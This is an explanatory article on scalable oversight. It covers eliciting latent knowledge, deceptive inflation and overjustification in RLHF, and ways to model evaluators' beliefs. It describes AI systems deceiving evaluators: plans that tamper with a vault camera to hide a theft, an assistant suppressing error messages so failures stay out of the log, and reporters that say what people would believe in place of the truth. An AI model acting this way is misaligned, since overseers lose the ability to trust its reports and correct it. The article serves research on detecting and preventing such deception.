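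The video will look good whether a plan stops the thief, ends with a convincing fake on the pedestal in place of the diamond, or leaves the camera showing a diamond that is no longer there. The people rating the videos want the diamond to be safe, but they can't tell these outcomes apart.

More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them. People would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it, and a capable enough system might still find a plan that fools people despite all the sensors.

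The predictor may contain the missing information. To predict correctly that the camera will show a diamond after a theft, it has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. If people could get an honest answer from it about whether the diamond was still there, they could reject the plan without understanding the trick. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting such answers eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

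### Two kinds of reporter

Developers could add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. They would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

- A direct translator works out what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond and expresses it in human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
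- A human simulator takes only the plan and the video from the predictor, and then predicts what a person who saw them would believe.

Both give the same answers in simple cases. They differ when the camera is misleading.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
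| A thief takes it openly | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and the camera hides this | A diamond | No | Yes |

If the training examples come only from the top two rows, both reporters fit them perfectly, and nobody knows which one training will produce. If a few examples from the bottom row are accidentally included, people will mistakenly label them "yes", and training will then favour the human simulator because it gives the same wrong answer.

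The human simulator fails because it perfectly predicts what the evaluator would say. She wants to know where the diamond is, but it tells her only what the video already makes her believe. On the definition reading this would not be a failure, since its answer is always the one she would give. Christiano and colleagues deliberately restrict the problem to plain facts like the diamond's location, so their argument doesn't depend on whether people can be wrong about values.

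"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" tests each proposed solution by looking for any plausible case in which it would fail, however unusual. One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and supply the correct labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find, and the operator exploits the ninth. An observer who checks only three of the others will miss the attack, so the operator's labels penalise a reporter that copies this observer. But a reporter could simulate someone who checks all hundred. It would match the operator's labels and still overlook an attack based on physics that no human understands.

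Another proposal is to use AI assistants, trained by methods such as iterated amplification, to teach people what the predictor has learned. Even if the assistants are honest and work as intended, explaining the predictor's knowledge might take far more computation than training the predictor did. Developers without that much computation would still have evaluators who knew less than the system. Christiano raises this objection even though he proposed amplification himself.

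The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. Suppose two worlds produce identical footage, but the diamond is safe in one and a hacked camera hides its theft in the other. A human simulator has to answer identically in both, while a direct translator can give different answers. Developers can therefore penalise the simulator, but a reporter might also vary its answers for reasons unrelated to the diamond.

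### Feedback from a partial view

Another approach is to model what the evaluator believes, and use that to interpret her feedback. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study RLHF when the evaluator sees only part of what the system does. She sees an observation $o$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about how likely each possible sequence of events $s$ is. If $G(s)$ is what a sequence is really worth to her, then a sequence that produces the observation $o$ appears to be worth

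$$G_{\text{obs}} = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

Ordinary RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$ and trains the system to do whatever looks best to her.

In their main example, an assistant has installed the drivers for a graphics card, which is worth 1 point. It can then try to install CUDA, which lets other programs use the card for computing. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also use a command that keeps error messages out of the log, and we can suppose that hiding a failure this way subtracts one more point. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant stopped after installing the drivers or failed and hid it.

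The table compares two situations. A fairly trusting evaluator thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of hiding a failure, and the installation works half the time. A suspicious evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90%, and the installation works only 10% of the time.

| What the assistant does | Trusting: true value | Trusting: apparent value | Suspicious: true value | Suspicious: apparent value |
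|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Hiding errors looks best to the trusting evaluator. Half the time the installation works and she sees 11 points. Otherwise she sees a silent log, which she values at −2 although the real result is −5. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the system looks better to the evaluator than the best policy would, and she overestimates it by more than she would the best policy. In this case RLHF would lead to honest logging only if she were more than 83% sure that a silent log hid a failure.

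Greater suspicion causes a different problem. The assistant would serve the suspicious evaluator best by stopping after the drivers, but she would suspect that it was hiding a failure. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because she can at least see in the log what happened. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which means giving up value so that the evaluator underestimates the system less. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

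They also proved that when the same events always produce the same observations, a policy that RLHF ranks highest but is not truly the best must show at least one of these two faults compared with a truly best policy that RLHF ranks lower. Neither fault requires an intention to deceive. The first fault occurred in practice when people approved more faulty programs after RLHF because the programs passed the few simple tests those people ran.

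Lang and colleagues then gave the learning algorithm the evaluator's exact beliefs. They tested this with simulated evaluators in four cases where ordinary RLHF had chosen the wrong policy. The corrected method found the best policy in three of the cases but failed with the trusting evaluator described above. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors, so her choices reveal only an average of the values she places on the two kinds of success. The algorithm could assign a very high value to successes with the hiding command and still fit all her choices. The data were also insufficient for the suspicious evaluator, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck.

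### Recovering values from mistaken ratings

People don't assign a probability to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider it more realistic that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program works or contains a security hole. Let $\lambda_i(\xi)$ be how strongly feature $i$ is really present in a trajectory $\xi$, which is a full record of what the system did. Let $\epsilon_i(o)$ be how strongly the evaluator believes it is present after seeing $o$, and let $R_i$ be how much she values it. The true return (the total value of the trajectory to her) and her rating are then

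$$G(\xi) = \sum_i \lambda_i(\xi)\, R_i \qquad\qquad G_O(o) = \sum_i \epsilon_i(o)\, R_i$$

Her values $R_i$ are the same in both formulas. A developer who knows what she believed can infer her values from her ratings, then apply those values to what really happened. In the vault example, the direct translator reports $\lambda$ and the human simulator reports $\epsilon$.

A simplified version of their coding example has two features: a working program, which the evaluator values at 3, and a security hole, which she values at −5. She can always see whether the program works, but she often misses a security hole.

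| Program | Really works, really has a hole | What she believes | Her rating | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 3 | −2 |
| C | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | −2 | −2 |

Suppose the developer has only her ratings of A and B. They show that a working program is worth 3, but not how she values security holes, because she didn't think either program had one. A value of +5 for a hole fits her ratings as well as −5 does, and a system trained on +5 would add holes on purpose.

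Lang and Forré call the differences between the returns that fit the ratings and the true return the ambiguity, and prove that it equals

$$\Lambda(\ker \mathcal{E} \cap \mathcal{V})$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ contains all the values the developer considers possible, and $\ker \mathcal{E}$ contains the changes in values that leave every rating the same. $\Lambda$ converts those changes into changes in the true return. In the example, changing the value of a hole affects neither rating but affects the true return of B, so there is an ambiguity.

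The ambiguity disappears when every permitted change in values that preserves all the ratings also preserves every true return. Lang and Forré call a belief model with this property complete. A belief model is complete whenever the true features of each trajectory are a weighted sum of beliefs that the evaluator forms about some observations. The example fails this condition because the evaluator's only belief after A and B is (1, 0), and no multiple of that gives (1, 1).

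Program C has a hole that the evaluator can see. Her rating of −2 shows that a hole lowers a program's value to her by 5. The developer can then work out that B, which has a hole she missed, is also worth −2 to her, even though she rated it 3. This works as long as she notices a hole in some program and the developer knows which holes she noticed.

Ordinary reward learning would treat B and C as the same kind of program with two conflicting ratings. If it fitted the average of those ratings, its estimate of a hole's value would be −2.5, half the correct figure. If the evaluator missed nine holes out of ten, the estimate would be −0.5.

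Knowing what people are likely to value can also remove an ambiguity. Lang and Forré describe a hand that should press a button on a two-by-two grid, while the evaluator watches from one side and can't see how far away anything is. They assume that only pressing the button can earn a reward, and that the evaluator doesn't care about the scene's orientation. Her ratings then determine the return completely, which they wouldn't do without the assumption about orientation.

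### Beliefs about what the agent can do

An evaluator may see everything that happened and still be wrong about how capable the agent is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The evaluator sees the car complete part of each route safely. If she expects it to drive perfectly, she will prefer the cliff road. If the car is less skilful after training than she assumed, her preference may lead it to drive off the edge.

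In this model, the evaluator judges an action by its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation, assuming the agent then acts as she expects. The probability that she prefers one clip to another follows the usual logistic rule, with each clip's total advantage in place of its score. Advantage resembles the regret measure from the driving game with coins, except that regret assumes the best possible behaviour.

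The ideal belief, according to Dandekar and colleagues, is one that leads her to give the preferences that produce the best policy training can achieve. If training can produce a perfect driver, she should assume perfect driving. If it can't, she should allow for mistakes. They prove that if her estimate of an action's value differs from the ideal by $\delta$ in one situation, the trained policy loses at most

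$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight on the future. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of one point costs at most ten. The proof assumes that she makes no random errors and that the agent learns about each situation separately, so it does not apply directly to neural networks, in which learning about one situation affects behaviour in others.

Further simulations used a seven-by-seven grid with a goal worth 200 points and two cliff squares that cost 200. The agent took random actions a fixed proportion of the time. A simulated evaluator gave preferences based on her own assumption about that proportion. The table shows the average return after training.

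| Evaluator assumes | Agent 0% random | Agent 10% random | Agent 30% random | Agent 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% random | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% random | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% random | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% random | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Assuming the correct level of randomness gave the best result for three of the four agents. For the agent that was 10% random, assuming no randomness was better. Smaller errors were not always less harmful. For the agent that was 50% random, assuming 10% gave a worse result than assuming none.

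To test whether real people's preferences depend on such beliefs, Dandekar and colleagues collected data from 259 people. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. After quality checks and equalizing the groups, 46 people remained in each.

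People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving significantly more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have given the more cautious answers. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no introductory video.

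The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, so the effect on ordinary ratings could differ. Seeing a crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they think of this car. Dandekar and colleagues tried to address this by asking the two groups which skills the car should learn. GPT-4 scored the comments of those who had seen the crash as less favourable about the car's safety. This suggests that their beliefs about the car had changed, but it doesn't establish that this caused the change in their preferences.

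Dandekar and colleagues recommend correcting evaluators' beliefs before collecting their preferences. Developers could tell evaluators about the system's known limitations, or regularly show them what the current system does. The examples should be representative, because a developer who left out crashes could steer evaluators towards the preferences the developer wanted.

### Checking a model of someone's beliefs

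A belief model separates what a person values from what she mistakenly believes, but only if it is right about her beliefs. The developer can't always check this from her ratings. Suppose again that the developer has only her ratings of programs A and B. She may have rated B highly because she missed the hole, or because she noticed it and didn't mind, perhaps because nobody will use the program again. Both explanations predict a rating of 3. The belief model has the same role here as the error model in the cake example.

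The cost of a wrong belief model depends on how much she noticed. Suppose she was only half convinced that C had a hole, and so rated it 0.5. A developer who assumes she was certain will value a hole at −2.5 instead of −5. In general, if the strength of her belief was $b$ and the developer assumes $\tilde b$, the inferred value is

$$\tilde R = R \cdot \frac{b}{\tilde b}$$

Assuming 100% when the truth is 95% makes the value 5% too small. Assuming 5% when the truth is 10% doubles it, to −10. Lang and colleagues prove more generally, for their own model, that sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return when there is no ambiguity. Their guarantee weakens as the observations come closer to leaving an ambiguity.

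The developer can learn more by measuring beliefs separately from ratings. For example, it could plant holes in some programs and ask the evaluator whether she thinks each program has a hole as she rates it. It could also point out the hole in B and ask her to rate the program again. If her rating falls from 3 to −2, she had probably missed the hole. If it stays at 3, she probably doesn't mind the hole.

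These checks need someone who knows the facts, so they work for planted holes but not for a theft from the vault that no person could detect.

Lang and Forré's paper is theoretical, and they suggest testing the method first on simulated evaluators whose features and beliefs researchers choose. In a small enough environment, researchers could calculate the ambiguity exactly, predict when the method should succeed, and compare its results with ordinary RLHF's. They could also vary how much the evaluator sees. Success would confirm that the method works with a correct belief model, but researchers would still have to find a correct model of real people's beliefs.

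### When the exact beliefs are unknown

Nobody has a complete list of the features that a person cares about, so Lang and Forré also propose using a covering model, which is flexible enough to reproduce every combination of true returns and ratings that the correct belief model allows. If a covering model is also complete, any values in it that fit the ratings will give the correct return for every trajectory, so the developer doesn't need to know the person's real features. But a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the correct one, so it may need a wider range of observations.

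One proposal is to model the evaluator's beliefs with a large AI model, using the numbers inside its network as features. One version of the model would process everything that happened, and another would represent only what the evaluator understood. The developer would fit a weighted sum of the second version's features to the evaluator's ratings, then apply the same weights to the first version's features to calculate the true return. This method assumes that human concepts are weighted sums of the network's internal numbers, which research that extracts readable concepts from language models partly supports.

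The version that represents the evaluator's understanding is the most speculative part, and Lang and Forré suggest three ways to make it:

- Give the same AI model only what the evaluator saw. This suits cases in which information is simply missing, such as events outside the camera's view. It doesn't suit program B, because a capable model might notice a hole in code that the evaluator had read without seeing the problem.
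- Instruct the model to think like a typical human evaluator. This might change its answers without changing its internal features.
- Use an earlier and less capable version from the model's training, in the hope that it has the same blind spots as the evaluator. But a weak model may overlook different things from a person.

Researchers could test these ideas with sparse autoencoders, tools that convert a network's internal numbers into features people can read. For program B, the version that represents the evaluator should have no feature for a security hole. If it has one, the developer will match that feature to her rating of 3 and conclude that she doesn't mind holes, which is the mistake the belief model was supposed to prevent.

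Lang and colleagues suggest two alternatives that don't require a model of the evaluator's beliefs. Developers could combine many cheap ratings based on partial information with fewer, more expensive ones from people who see everything. This works only if someone can, at least occasionally, see and understand everything. Developers could also let the evaluator question the system about what it did, but the answers would help her only if they came from something like the direct translator.
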